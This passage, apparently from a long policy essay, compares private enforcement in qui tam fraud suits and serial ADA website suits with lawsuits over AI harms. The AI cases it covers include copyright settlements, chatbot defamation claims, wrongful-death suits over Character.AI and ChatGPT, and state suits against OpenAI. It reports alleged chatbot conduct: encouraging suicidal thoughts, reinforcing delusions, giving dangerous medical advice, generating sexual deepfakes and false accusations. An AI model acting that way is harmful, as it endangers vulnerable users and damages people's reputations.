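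I would not rely too heavily on the longer investigations or the higher rate of joining. One of the three decisions stopped the department from influencing settlements in suits it had not joined, which gave it a reason to join more of them regardless of their quality. An investigation can also take longer because a case is confusing. A defendant that could lose more may pay to settle a case it would once have fought. The data also omit about 2,500 suits from the period that were still under seal.

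Critics also worry that employees will go straight to the government for the money when their employer could have fixed the problem. Dey and colleagues found that the share of relators who had complained internally first did not fall. According to the relators' legal complaints, which give only one side, most companies ignored these warnings, about 10% tried to cover the problem up, and only 6% opened an internal investigation.

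Junior employees can evidently know enough to support a large case. About 70% of the relators whose court papers Dey and colleagues could obtain were employees, and most of those were rank-and-file staff. The staff's suits settled 25% of the time, for about $17 million on average, compared with 33% and about $23 million for suits by upper management.

Bringing a qui tam suit can harm an employee's career and income. In Dyck and colleagues' smaller sample, 82% of the employees who gave their names, a group of only 17, said that they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Dey and colleagues followed up to 1,168 relators and compared them with similar colleagues at the same companies. The relators' income was as much as $6,500 a year lower, even ten years later. Their expected reward was about $140,000, which would cover the loss for about 21 years. But that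 reward is an average, and most suits never settle, so many relators lose income and receive nothing.

Some people and law firms bring these suits repeatedly. Engstrom (2012), in *Harnessing the Private Attorney General*, found that firms specialising in relators' cases won more often than less experienced firms and uncovered larger frauds. Repeat relators won less often than first-timers but recovered substantially more when they did win. Their failure rate alone is therefore a poor measure of their value. For example, a relator who wins one suit in ten for $50 million recovers an average of $5 million per suit filed, compared with $1.5 million for one who wins three in ten for $5 million each. This comparison leaves out the burden on defendants in the failed suits.

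### The constitutional challenge in *Zafirov*

The Supreme Court may yet decide that private people cannot bring these suits. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, accused an employer of sending Medicare false diagnosis codes to get higher payments. The government declined to join. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida, Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, dismissed the case, ruling that relators exercise the power of federal officers without being appointed as the Constitution requires.

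On September 1, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that ruling in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026). The court reasoned that a federal officer holds a continuing position and a relator does not, because the relator's role ends with the case, the pay is a one-time share of any winnings, and no successor can take over. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions on FCA* (2026) emphasizes that the decision is narrow. The judges sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether qui tam suits take executive power from the president or prevent the president from seeing that the laws are faithfully executed.

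Three Supreme Court justices raised doubts of this kind in 2023, and two judges of the appeals court that covers Texas have since urged it to reconsider its approval of qui tam suits. Janssen made similar arguments in its appeal against the $1.6 billion judgment, but the court handling that appeal sent the case to a mediator after a hearing in March 2026. The Justice Department still defends the suits, and the law firms Morgan Lewis and Morrison Foerster both expect the question to reach the Supreme Court.

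According to the Congressional Research Service, courts have generally upheld the Act so far because the government keeps enough control over each case. The ruling against Jackson may therefore help other relators by confirming that the government can stop a suit even after letting it go ahead.

### Insiders at AI companies

Outsiders can prompt a model as often as they like without learning that its developer skipped a planned safety test, released the model despite a bad result, or left its monitoring off for a month. An employee might know all of this. The fraud studies suggest that a reward would bring more such employees forward, and that many would be ordinary staff.

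The False Claims Act would cover only a few AI cases, because it applies only when someone knowingly cheats the government of money. An employee might have a qui tam claim if a company sold a medical chatbot to a federal hospital system and falsely certified that it had tested the chatbot for dangerous advice. The employee would have no such claim if the company told the same lie only to ordinary subscribers, however many people the chatbot hurt. The closest precedent is probably cybersecurity, where the Justice Department pursues contractors that knowingly violate the security requirements in their contracts. Covington reports that these settlements totaled more than $52 million in fiscal 2025, triple the previous year's total.

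Even a good case might move too slowly, because two years under seal is longer than most AI models stay on the market. Security researchers usually report a flaw to the developer first, so that the developer can fix it before attackers find out. The seal instead keeps the developer uninformed while the government investigates. Secrecy makes sense for billing fraud, where a warning would let the company destroy evidence. But if a model gives dangerous medical advice, secrecy could leave patients at risk, unless the employee had also complained internally.

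The government may also do a poor job of screening suits against its own suppliers. An agency that has built its work around an AI system has reasons to want an end to a suit over that system, as health officials did in Jackson's case. Engstrom found the department less willing to take on Fortune 100 companies, which include Google and Microsoft.

Laws written for AI have so far concentrated on protecting insiders. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most capable models from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities. Large developers must also let staff report problems anonymously inside the company. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. But only the state's attorney general can seek fines for breaches of the law's safety rules, and employees get no share.

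Legal protection alone may not change much. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal, protected corporate whistleblowers, and Dyck and colleagues found no evidence of an effect. Their data ended only two years later, so this is a weak test. But a law against retaliation at best puts employees back where they were before they spoke, and it doesn't help someone whose next employer quietly decides not to hire them.

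Whistleblower awards cover AI insiders only in narrow cases. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and might reward someone who showed that an AI company had misled investors about its safety testing. In 2025 US senators introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal exports of advanced AI chips. A broader bill from the same year, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, offered reinstatement and back pay but no reward. Its sponsor, Chuck Grassley, had led the 1986 expansion of the False Claims Act. Dey and colleagues note that the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive does not require member states to pay rewards.

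Adding an award to a law like SB 53 would be hard. The False Claims Act can pay insiders millions because it triples a loss that the government can calculate. A skipped safety test may cause no loss until something goes wrong. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000 per violation, less than many researchers at the leading companies earn in a year. A legislature could offer a large fixed sum instead, but an employee might then earn as much for reporting a late form as for reporting a hidden danger. To avoid that, a regulator would have to judge how serious each reported violation was before paying.

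## What serial disability-access suits show about coverage

Under American disability law, private plaintiffs receive about as much for a minor violation as for a serious one. Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 requires shops, hotels, restaurants and other businesses open to the public to give disabled customers equal access. A private plaintiff who wins gets a court order to remove the barrier and legal fees from the business, but no damages. Some states add damages of their own. California's Unruh Act provides $4,000 for a violation, whether the barrier stopped a blind customer from buying a T-shirt or from refilling a prescription.

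Plaintiffs file where the courts are most favorable to them. Launey and Vu (2026), who track these cases for Seyfarth, a law firm that defends businesses, counted 3,117 federal suits over inaccessible websites in 2025. New York's federal courts received 1,021 of them and California's only four, although California led the country in federal suits over all types of access barriers, including steps and parking spaces, with 3,252. Blind shoppers in both states use the same websites, but appeals courts in California have ruled that the ADA does not apply to online-only businesses, while most New York trial judges who have considered the question have ruled that it does.

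### Whether a tester can sue

Some of these plaintiffs are testers, people who visit a business or use a product to check whether it breaks the law. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a property company had told a black tester that it had no apartments and a white tester that it did. The Supreme Court held that the black tester could sue even without having wanted an apartment, because the Fair Housing Act gives people a right to truthful information about available housing.

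Deborah Laufer sued hundreds of hotels under the ADA because their websites did not state whether they had accessible rooms. Most settled, but one fought the suit, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023). Laufer then dropped her claims, and the Court dismissed the case without deciding whether testers like her have standing. In a separate opinion, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that he would have ruled against Laufer because the ADA forbids discrimination but creates no right to information (Koya 2026).

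Federal judges have since become more willing to ask whether a plaintiff really meant to buy anything. Vu, Launey and Ryan (2026) report on a suit against Cuddle Clones, which makes expensive plush replicas of customers' pets. The plaintiff had filed more than 57 website suits. Of these, 22 were over purchases attempted within four days, of items ranging from vitamins to a solar generator. According to the complaint, the plaintiff wanted a "pet toy", which the company does not sell. The judge ordered discovery and a hearing on the plaintiff's intentions.

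Scrutiny of this kind can expose a staged purchase, but a website may be unusable for blind customers whether or not the plaintiff wanted the product. Scrutiny also moves suits elsewhere. Federal website suits in New York fell from 2,560 in 2022 to 1,021 in 2025, while many plaintiffs went to state courts with looser requirements and some New York law firms began filing in Illinois.

### From automated scan to settlement

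A suit over a website can begin with a free tool that checks a page's code against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a technical standard that requires, for example, a text description for images. The Justice Department has never set a uniform technical standard for businesses' websites, according to Business Law Today's *Digital Accessibility Under Title III of the ADA*, but courts and settlements cite WCAG.

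In *The Economics of ADA Website Claims*, Rosenthal (2026) interviewed John Magliery, a lawyer who defends businesses against these claims. According to the interview, plaintiffs' firms are drawn to errors that anyone can find in thirty seconds and to companies that would rather pay $5,000 to settle than $25,000 to fight. The interview appeared on the blog of UsableNet, which sells accessibility services and so benefits when businesses worry about lawsuits.

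A client, often a blind person, then tries to buy something from the site with a screen reader, which reads the page aloud. The lawyer puts the company's name, the product and the date into a complaint the firm has used before. Most defendants settle, because a business with an inaccessible website has few defences.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) describes one such template. Juan Alcazar, who is blind, sued the clothing retailer Fashion Nova in February 2020. Over three months he filed 15 more class actions, against companies including Shake Shack and Rite Aid, and each alleged the same four barriers word for word. His lawyers have brought more than 500 such suits, and the vast majority ended in undisclosed settlements with individual plaintiffs.

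Identical complaints against different companies can still be true, because websites often have the same faults. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation that scans the million most popular home pages every year, found that six kinds of error made up 96% of the errors its scanner detected (WebAIM, 2025).

The bigger weakness of these suits is in getting websites repaired. Fashion Nova fought the case for five years, then agreed to pay $5.15 million. The lawyers asked for about $2.5 million in fees and costs, leaving about $2.43 million for blind Californians who filed claims. Blind customers in other states would get no money, only a one-sentence promise to bring the website into "substantial conformance" with WCAG. The Justice Department asked the court to reject the deal because nobody had to check that Fashion Nova kept the promise. The plaintiff's lawyers had the right to audit the site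 at their own expense, but they appear to have let the deadline pass.

The department's expert also found that the website for submitting claims had serious barriers for blind users. Alcazar's side disputed this, and the court set an evidentiary hearing, according to Hinckley Allen's *DOJ Signals Heightened Scrutiny of ADA Website Accessibility Compliance Efforts*.

### A few firms and more plaintiffs without lawyers

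By Seyfarth's count, plaintiffs filed 2,722 federal Title III suits in 2013, a record 11,452 in 2021, 8,667 in 2025 and 5,006 in the first half of 2026. Website suits grew from 814 in 2017 to about 3,100 in 2025, or 36% of that year's total. For 2024, Seyfarth found 2,452 federal website suits, while Accessibility.com's *2024 Website Accessibility Lawsuit Complete Report* found only 1,202. Seyfarth searches case descriptions for keywords and then checks the results by hand, so it may miss some cases. It also leaves out state courts, where UsableNet's *2025 Year End Digital Accessibility Lawsuit Report* found another 1,919 suits in New York and California alone.

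UsableNet's *The State of ADA App and Web Accessibility Lawsuits in 2024* attributes 84% of the roughly 4,600 website and app accessibility suits of 2023 to ten law firms and about 25 repeat plaintiffs. In Missouri, one plaintiff with one law firm brought all 121 website suits of 2024 and 2025. Without that plaintiff, Missouri might have had no website suits in those years, even though its websites would have been just as hard to use.

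Plaintiffs without lawyers filed 1,774 federal Title III suits in 2024 and 1,867 in the first nine months of 2025, according to Vu (2025). The monthly average rose 40%, from about 148 to 207. Vu, who defends businesses at Seyfarth, links the rise to AI tools. The firm's lawyers have seen opponents cite court decisions that do not exist and produce long briefs faster than anyone could type them.

These signs show that some plaintiffs use AI, but not that AI caused the increase of more than 500 suits in nine months. Koya quotes Vu as saying that a team of five partners had handled at least four cases against AI-assisted plaintiffs between mid-2025 and March 2026. Total federal Title III suits also fell by 2% in 2025, despite any extra suits from AI users.

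A plaintiff who sues without a lawyer has no legal fees to recover from the business, so under federal law the suit can bring only the repair and any settlement the business agrees to pay. The business may settle even a weak claim, because it needs a lawyer to respond. Vu describes plaintiffs who file briefs opposing even routine requests for more time, and advises companies not to pay them just to end the suit.

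### What the suits find and miss

Automated scanners detect only some accessibility barriers. HTTP Archive (2025) cites a comparison of popular scanners in which each found fewer than half of the errors. A scanner can detect that an image has no description but usually cannot determine whether a description is accurate. It also cannot reliably test whether a blind customer can get from the product page to the end of the checkout.

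Disabled users may care most about problems that an audit treats as minor. In a comment on WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026), a volunteer who adapts computers for disabled people complained about cookie-consent pop-ups, which appear on almost every new site with a different layout each time. Someone who needs 10 to 15 seconds to move a pointer to a button must repeat that effort for each one. This is one person's account, but it describes a repeated obstacle that a count of coding errors would miss.

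Some errors that scanners do find rarely injure the usual plaintiff, a blind person who listens to the page. Low-contrast text, for example, was the most common error in WebAIM's 2025 scan, appearing on 79.1% of home pages. It hinders people with poor sight who read the screen, but it doesn't affect someone who listens to the page, so a blind plaintiff has no injury to sue over.

The law also does not cover some barriers that disabled people report. A blind shopper sued the clothing company Lululemon because its product tags had no codes that a smartphone could read. A New York judge dismissed the case in November 2025, ruling that the ADA requires equal access to goods but does not require a business to change the goods.

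The choice of defendants is uneven too. Private suits mostly target companies with annual revenue under $25 million, most of them retailers, according to The Economist's *An explosion of lawsuits is not making websites more accessible*. Magliery thinks smaller companies attract more claims partly because most large ones have taken real steps towards accessibility. Level Access, which sells accessibility services, instead says small and large businesses are targeted equally often. Neither description shows that a small business is more likely to be sued than a large one, since most businesses are small. But a small business may be less able to pay for a lawyer, which makes it easier to settle with.

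Plaintiffs have some reason to concentrate on retailers. Shopping sites averaged 71.2 detected errors per home page in 2025, the most of any category and 40% above the overall average. Education sites averaged 47.0 and health and fitness sites 47.7. But coverage also depends on how serious the harms are, not only on how many faults there are. One unlabelled button that stops a blind patient from booking an appointment may do more harm than 20 errors do to a shopper on a retail site.

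There are far fewer suits than faulty sites. In 2025, 94.8% of the million home pages WebAIM scanned failed, and there was one federal website suit for about every 300 failing pages. Many of those sites are foreign and outside American law, so the ratio of suits to failing pages must be higher for American businesses. However, UsableNet counted 1,427 federal suits that year against companies that had already been sued, about 45% of the federal total. Some of those companies may never have fixed their sites, and some may have attracted new suits because they had settled earlier ones.

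### Whether websites became more accessible

The table sets Seyfarth's count of federal website suits beside WebAIM's yearly failure rate, which Ott (2026) compiled.

| Year | Federal website suits | Home pages with detected WCAG failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,256 | 97.8% |
| 2020 | 2,523 | 98.1% |
| 2021 | 2,895 | 97.4% |
| 2022 | 3,255 | 96.8% |
| 2023 | 2,794 | 96.3% |
| 2024 | 2,452 | 95.9% |
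| 2025 | 3,117 | 94.8% |
| 2026 | not yet known | 95.9% |

Accessibility improved slightly while suits were rising, kept improving while they fell, and got worse after they rose again. More than 18,000 federal suits in seven years have not made the web accessible. They may still have kept it from being even worse, and a worldwide survey would not show much of an effect confined to American businesses. English-language home pages had 22% fewer errors than the average in 2025. American lawsuits could partly explain this, but so could many other differences between countries.

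The failure rate is also a crude measure, because a page that cuts its errors from 50 to one still fails. Errors per page fell from 56.8 in 2024 to 51 in 2025, then rose to 56.1 in 2026. But pages became 22.5% more complex between 2025 and 2026, according to Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (2026). On those figures, the share of page elements with an error fell from about 4.1% to 3.6%. That may suggest more careful coding, but a blind visitor still meets about five more errors per page than in 2025.

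A better test would compare companies that were sued with similar companies that were not. Researchers have done this on a small scale, using archived pages from five organisations, including AOL, Southwest Airlines and Priceline. They found evidence of improvement after the suits at three of the five, and weaker evidence at the other two. They chose cases that were convenient to study, so the result may not apply to the thousands of template suits that end in private settlements.

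People who work in the field disagree about how much these suits improve accessibility. The accessibility consultant Karl Groves opposes mass demand letters, but concedes in *Drive-by demand letters and lawsuit threats do not help advance accessibility* that legal threats make websites more accessible almost immediately. Jason Taylor of UsableNet told The Economist that lawsuits had "significantly" improved accessibility, though large companies might find it cheaper to settle than to do the work properly. Jeffrey Gotlieb, a lawyer who brings such suits, was not sure the suits deterred anyone beyond the defendants.

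Companies can sometimes get a suit dismissed by repairing their websites. A federal judge in New York recently dismissed a blind customer's suit against an online seller of sunglasses. The seller had worked with an accessibility consultant since 2023, and showed that it had fixed the one minor problem the consultant found after the suit began. The plaintiff offered no contrary evidence. The plaintiff could still amend the complaint or sue again in state court, but Vu and colleagues present the case as a reason to keep records of accessibility work.

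### Overlay widgets

Fear of lawsuits also created a market for overlays, a cheaper form of protection. An overlay is software that a business adds to its website to correct accessibility faults automatically, without rewriting the site. accessiBe advertised its AI-powered overlay, accessWidget, as a way for any business to comply with the ADA and WCAG within 48 hours for $490 a year, according to the regulator's complaint, as quoted by the law firm Fredrikson. If the overlay worked, it would save money for a business that expected to pay $5,000 per settlement.

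In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against accessiBe. The agency alleged that the company's accessWidget product did not make every customer's website compliant, in some cases failing on basics such as menus, headings and images, and that accessiBe had presented paid reviews as independent opinions. The company agreed to pay $1 million, and the FTC's final order bars it from promising compliance without evidence.

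Installing an accessibility overlay, or widget, did not protect companies from suits either. Plaintiffs sued 1,023 companies with a widget on their websites in 2024, according to UsableNet's *2024 Year End ADA Web Lawsuit Report* (2024), and many complaints cited the widget itself as a barrier. The count doesn't show that a widget makes a suit more likely, because many websites have one. The vendor accessiBe alone advertises more than 100,000 customer websites.

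accessiBe still promises protection in court on its sales page, and states that no customer has ever lost a court case because accessWidget failed to support a site's accessibility. Since most of these cases settle, a customer could pay several plaintiffs without losing in court. The overlay can therefore be worth buying for its apparent legal value even if disabled users gain nothing from it, and a cosmetic safety fix might be worthwhile to an AI developer for the same reason.

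### Why advocates defend serial suits

Disability-rights groups reply that serial plaintiffs are almost the only people enforcing Title III. Disability World's *Serial plaintiffs versus individual plaintiffs* (2026) summarises the argument of three such groups, including the National Federation of the Blind. The law offers disabled people no damages and the Justice Department brings few cases, so the only people with a financial reason to sue are lawyers who can collect fees. The groups argue that almost nobody would enforce the law if Congress took away those fees.

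Recent government policy supports their premise. The Justice Department has become less active on the accessibility of business websites under the current administration, according to Jenkins, Launey and Egan (2026). Vu and colleagues also expect no new Title III regulations, because a presidential order requires agencies to repeal ten rules for each one they add. Both observations come from lawyers who defend businesses and so have no obvious reason to exaggerate the need for private suits.

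Filing many similar suits also looks more reasonable given how much of the web some people cannot use. With detectable errors on about 95% of popular home pages, a blind person could meet barriers at a dozen companies in one evening of shopping. Suing one company would leave the other 11 sites unchanged. Most people who meet these barriers will never sue, so those who do will tend to file many suits. The Cuddle Clones complaint is suspicious more because of its statements about the product than because four days of attempted purchases led to 22 suits.

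Businesses complain that the law gives them no clear standard. The law firm Olshan argues in *ADA Website Accessibility Lawsuits Likely to Continue to Surge* that a shop with hundreds of products cannot make every link work with every screen reader. That is a fair objection to suits over a single broken link, but a weaker one to suits over missing image descriptions and unlabelled forms, because the business can run the same free scan as the plaintiff's lawyer and fix many of the errors before anyone sues.

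Lainey Feingold, a disability-rights lawyer who helped negotiate the first American web-accessibility agreement 25 years ago, agrees with much of what both sides say. LFLegal's *5.15 Million Dollar Settlement in California Web Accessibility Class Action* (2025), published on Feingold's website, calls lawsuits critical to enforcement and says the possibility of suing helps get companies to negotiate. But it argues that too many lawyers now care more about fees than about access, and that the resulting fear pushes companies towards quick payments and overlays. Feingold also blames Fashion Nova for much of the lawyers' bill, because the company fought for five years when it could have spent the money on its website.

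Some private suits produce serious repairs. When the Justice Department objected to the Fashion Nova deal, it praised earlier settlements with the eyewear company Eyebobs and the bag maker LeSportsac, which also came from private class actions. Both settlements required staff training, regular audits by an accessibility consultant, tests with users and annual reports.

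## Which AI harms reach court and which do not

Lawsuits over AI, much like serial disability suits, cluster around faults that a lawyer can find cheaply and win money for. No federal law gives people a general right to sue over an unsafe AI system, so anyone who wants compensation has to fit the harm into one of the existing types of legal claim, most of which predate chatbots.

### What each law covers and what it pays

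These are the main claims that private people and companies can bring over AI in the United States.

| Claim | AI harm it can reach | Who may sue | What it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Copying protected works to train a model, or reproducing them in its output | The copyright owner | Losses and the infringer's profits, or a sum per work |
| Product liability and negligence | Injury from a defective or carelessly built system | The injured person | Proven losses, sometimes punitive damages |
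| Wrongful death | A death the system helped to cause | Close relatives or the estate | Losses from the death, under rules that vary by state |
| Defamation | A damaging false statement about an identifiable person or company | That person or company | Harm to reputation and income, sometimes punitive damages |
| Federal Wiretap Act | Intercepting private messages or calls | A party to the conversation | Usually $10,000, or actual losses if greater, plus legal fees |
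| California's wiretap law | Listening in without everyone's consent | A party to the conversation | $5,000 per violation, or three times actual losses |
| Illinois's biometric privacy law | Collecting face scans or voiceprints without written consent | The person scanned or recorded | $1,000 for a careless violation, $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one, plus legal fees |
| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots that lack required warnings or suicide precautions | A person injured by the violation | $1,000 per violation, or actual losses if greater, plus legal fees |
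| California's sexual-deepfake law | Fake sexual images of someone who did not consent | The person shown | $1,500 to $50,000, or up to $250,000 if malicious, plus legal fees |

Families who have lost a relative mostly sue for product liability and wrongful death. A jury can award millions of dollars for a death, so a fixed sum of $1,000 adds little.

SB 243, in force since January 2026, is one of the few laws in the table written for chatbots. Operators of companion chatbots must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. A tester who found a missing warning but was not harmed would probably collect nothing.

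Plaintiffs can recover more under wiretap law than under SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, even when the harm is smaller. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had phoned companies such as Verizon and Hulu claimed that Google's call-centre AI had listened in without their consent, and a federal judge let the claim proceed. Each such call could cost a company $5,000. A chatbot operator that ignored the suicide precautions in SB 243 would owe $1,000 per violation, or more if the user could prove a larger loss.

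According to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), Clearview AI built its facial-recognition database from billions of images taken from platforms like Facebook, and settled claims under the Illinois biometric law and several other states' privacy laws for $50 million. Clearview did not have that much cash, so it gave the people whose faces it had collected a 23% stake in the company.

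Victims of sexual deepfakes have more trouble finding someone who can pay. Nearly every state prohibits such images, but the person who made one may be anonymous or have no money. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes publishing them a crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. However, prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission enforce the act, and victims cannot sue under it. Some victims therefore sue the company whose tool made the image. In January 2026 the influencer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI, alleging that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of her for other users.

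The laws most concerned with catastrophic risk leave enforcement to officials. California's SB 53 leaves penalties to the state's attorney general, as will New York's RAISE Act when it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York law will require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Someone who discovered that a developer had ignored its plan for preventing an AI-assisted biological attack could tell the attorney general but could not sue over it. Illinois, by contrast, lets people sue for up to $5,000 if a company scans their face without permission.

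### Copyright and defamation suits

Information is Beautiful's *Who's Suing Whom in AI?* (2026) counts more than 100 suits against AI companies by June 2026, most of them over copyright. The best-known payment so far came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which three authors sued over the books used to train Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that the training was lawful, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from more than seven million pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. Edelson PC (2026), a law firm that sues AI companies, advertises this as the first settlement in the first certified copyright class action against an AI company.

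The settlement money was for how Anthropic obtained the books. The plaintiffs had not claimed that Claude reproduced their writing for users, and the settlement left such claims open. A red team could have tested Claude extensively without finding this fault, because it lay in the company's conduct rather than the model's answers. For the same reason, the settlement is not evidence about whether Claude is safe to use.

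Defamation suits concern what a model writes, but there are few of them. *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) listed six in November 2025, three against Google and one each against Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025, alleging that its chatbot had falsely placed him at the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled that August and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. In October 2025, Starbuck sued Google for $15 million, alleging that its models had generated false accusations of sexual assault and other crimes.

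Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, also sued Google. It alleges that AI-written search summaries included the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. It has asked for at least $110 million. By the end of 2025, neither suit against Google had reached trial, and OpenAI had won the one defamation case that a court had decided on the evidence, *Walters v. OpenAI*.

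Wolf River could name the false statement and point to contracts it had lost. With most chatbot errors, nobody can do both. For example, a chatbot that misinforms a million people about how a vaccine works has not defamed anyone.

### Suits over chatbot injuries

In October 2024 Megan Garcia filed what her lawyers describe as the first American wrongful-death suit against an AI company. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. Garcia sued Google, its parent company Alphabet, the app's maker Character Technologies, and the two founders of Character Technologies. The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred every claim, and that the app was not legally a "product".

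Judge Anne Conway's ruling of May 2025 let most of the claims go ahead. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of court filings published by an app company, reports that she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. It also reports that she treated the app as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app itself and not the ideas it expressed. She pointed to the alleged lack of age checks and of tools for reporting problems.

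A missing age check is easier to bring under product law than a bleak conversation about the meaning of life, even if the conversation did more damage. This gives later plaintiffs a reason to look for faults in the design of the product around a model.

Garcia's claims never went to trial. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reported an agreement in principle in January. The plaintiffs formally dropped the case on October 15, 2026, and the settlement terms are not on the docket. According to a filing in another family's case, which Moen quotes, the agreement was part of a wider settlement with "numerous claimants".

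Three days before that dismissal, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) attributes the filing to "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and says the app will close unless a buyer keeps it running. Bankruptcy normally halts private suits against the company and leaves the plaintiffs to share what remains with its other creditors, which affects families who sued late. Gibbs Mura's *Character.AI Charged With Teen Mental Health Harm in Lawsuit* describes one such case, which the firm filed in August 2026, two months before the bankruptcy. That suit also names Google, which has the money to pay damages.

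The best-known case against OpenAI, *Raine v. OpenAI*, was filed in San Francisco in August 2025 and has not gone before a jury. Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged the suicidal thoughts of their 16-year-old son, Adam, and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke the company's terms of use.

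Users and families of users who had died filed seven more suits on November 6, 2025. Their lawyers asked the California courts to bring those seven and the Raines' case before one judge. The Superior Court of California granted the request on February 3, 2026, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026, JCCP 5431). By then there were four more cases, so the order covered 12.

OpenAI supported the request to coordinate the cases, while Matthew Raine and one other plaintiff opposed it. Coordination can spare both sides from arguing the same point repeatedly, but the order also paused every case until a new judge took over and barred motions to force the release of evidence during the pause. The Raines had the most to lose from the delay because they had sued first. All eight cases in the original petition concerned the same ChatGPT model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT ten days after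 the order.

The number of suits then grew quickly. OpenAI faced eight product-liability suits in November 2025. By October 15, 2026, it faced around 80 injury and state suits, plus 29 over copyright, according to the unofficial count in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026). The eight and the 80 are not quite comparable, because the 80 also includes suits by states and other kinds of injury claim.

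The alleged harms have widened too. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Other suits concern harm to people who never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions, and both estates are suing. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Adams estate's suit in state court was not sufficient reason to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate. The ruling did not address whether ChatGPT was to blame.

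The largest group of suits by bystanders comes from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where a shooter attacked a school in February 2026. In April, families of people killed or injured filed seven suits alleging that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence and was negligent in not telling the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). Further suits in September alleged that public-relations officials had overruled the safety team's recommendation to report the account. OpenAI disputes this, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

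According to Moen, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of October 25, 2026. Two years of litigation had led to settlements and several rulings on whether cases could continue, but no verdict on whether a chatbot caused harm.

### The 13 complaints of October 13 and 14, 2026

OpenAI received 13 new complaints in two days, five from private plaintiffs and eight from state attorneys general (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

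One of the private suits is a proposed class action in federal court on behalf of a mother and her two children over how OpenAI obtained children's data. The other four are individual injury suits that the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and other firms filed in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law (2026) describes three of them. In one, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, alleges that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced Mathias that life was suffering and death was freedom. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of conversation brought on psychosis, from which both are recovering. Tech Justice Law expects these cases to join JCCP 5431.

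Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts, mainly accusing it of calling ChatGPT safe when it was not. They cite suicides, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice, and also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. No court has ruled on these claims yet. OpenAI said in a statement that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

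Florida had sued in June, so nine states are now suing OpenAI. (Chat GPT Is Eating the World also lists Pennsylvania, but the complaint it links to is against Character.AI.) The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies on the state's law against deceptive trade practices and on public nuisance, an old claim over conditions that endanger the community. Florida wants the court to stop the practices and to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

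In January 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue over an AI chatbot, and it is seeking a permanent order against Character.AI, civil penalties and the surrender of profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Penalties in a state suit go to the government, so an injured user may get nothing. But a state, unlike a private lawyer, can ask for changes to the product without first finding a client whose child has died.

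In August 2026 Meta settled a case that states had brought over children's safety on its social networks. Chat GPT Is Eating the World puts the settlement at $16.7 billion, and *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) puts it at $18 billion. Either figure is more than ten times the Bartz settlement.

Private lawyers are involved in these public suits too. The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, much like the template complaints in disability cases. Kentucky hired a plaintiffs' firm that had played a leading role in suits over opioids and social media. So the nine state suits should not count as nine independent investigations that reached the same conclusion.

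### How much of the harm the suits cover

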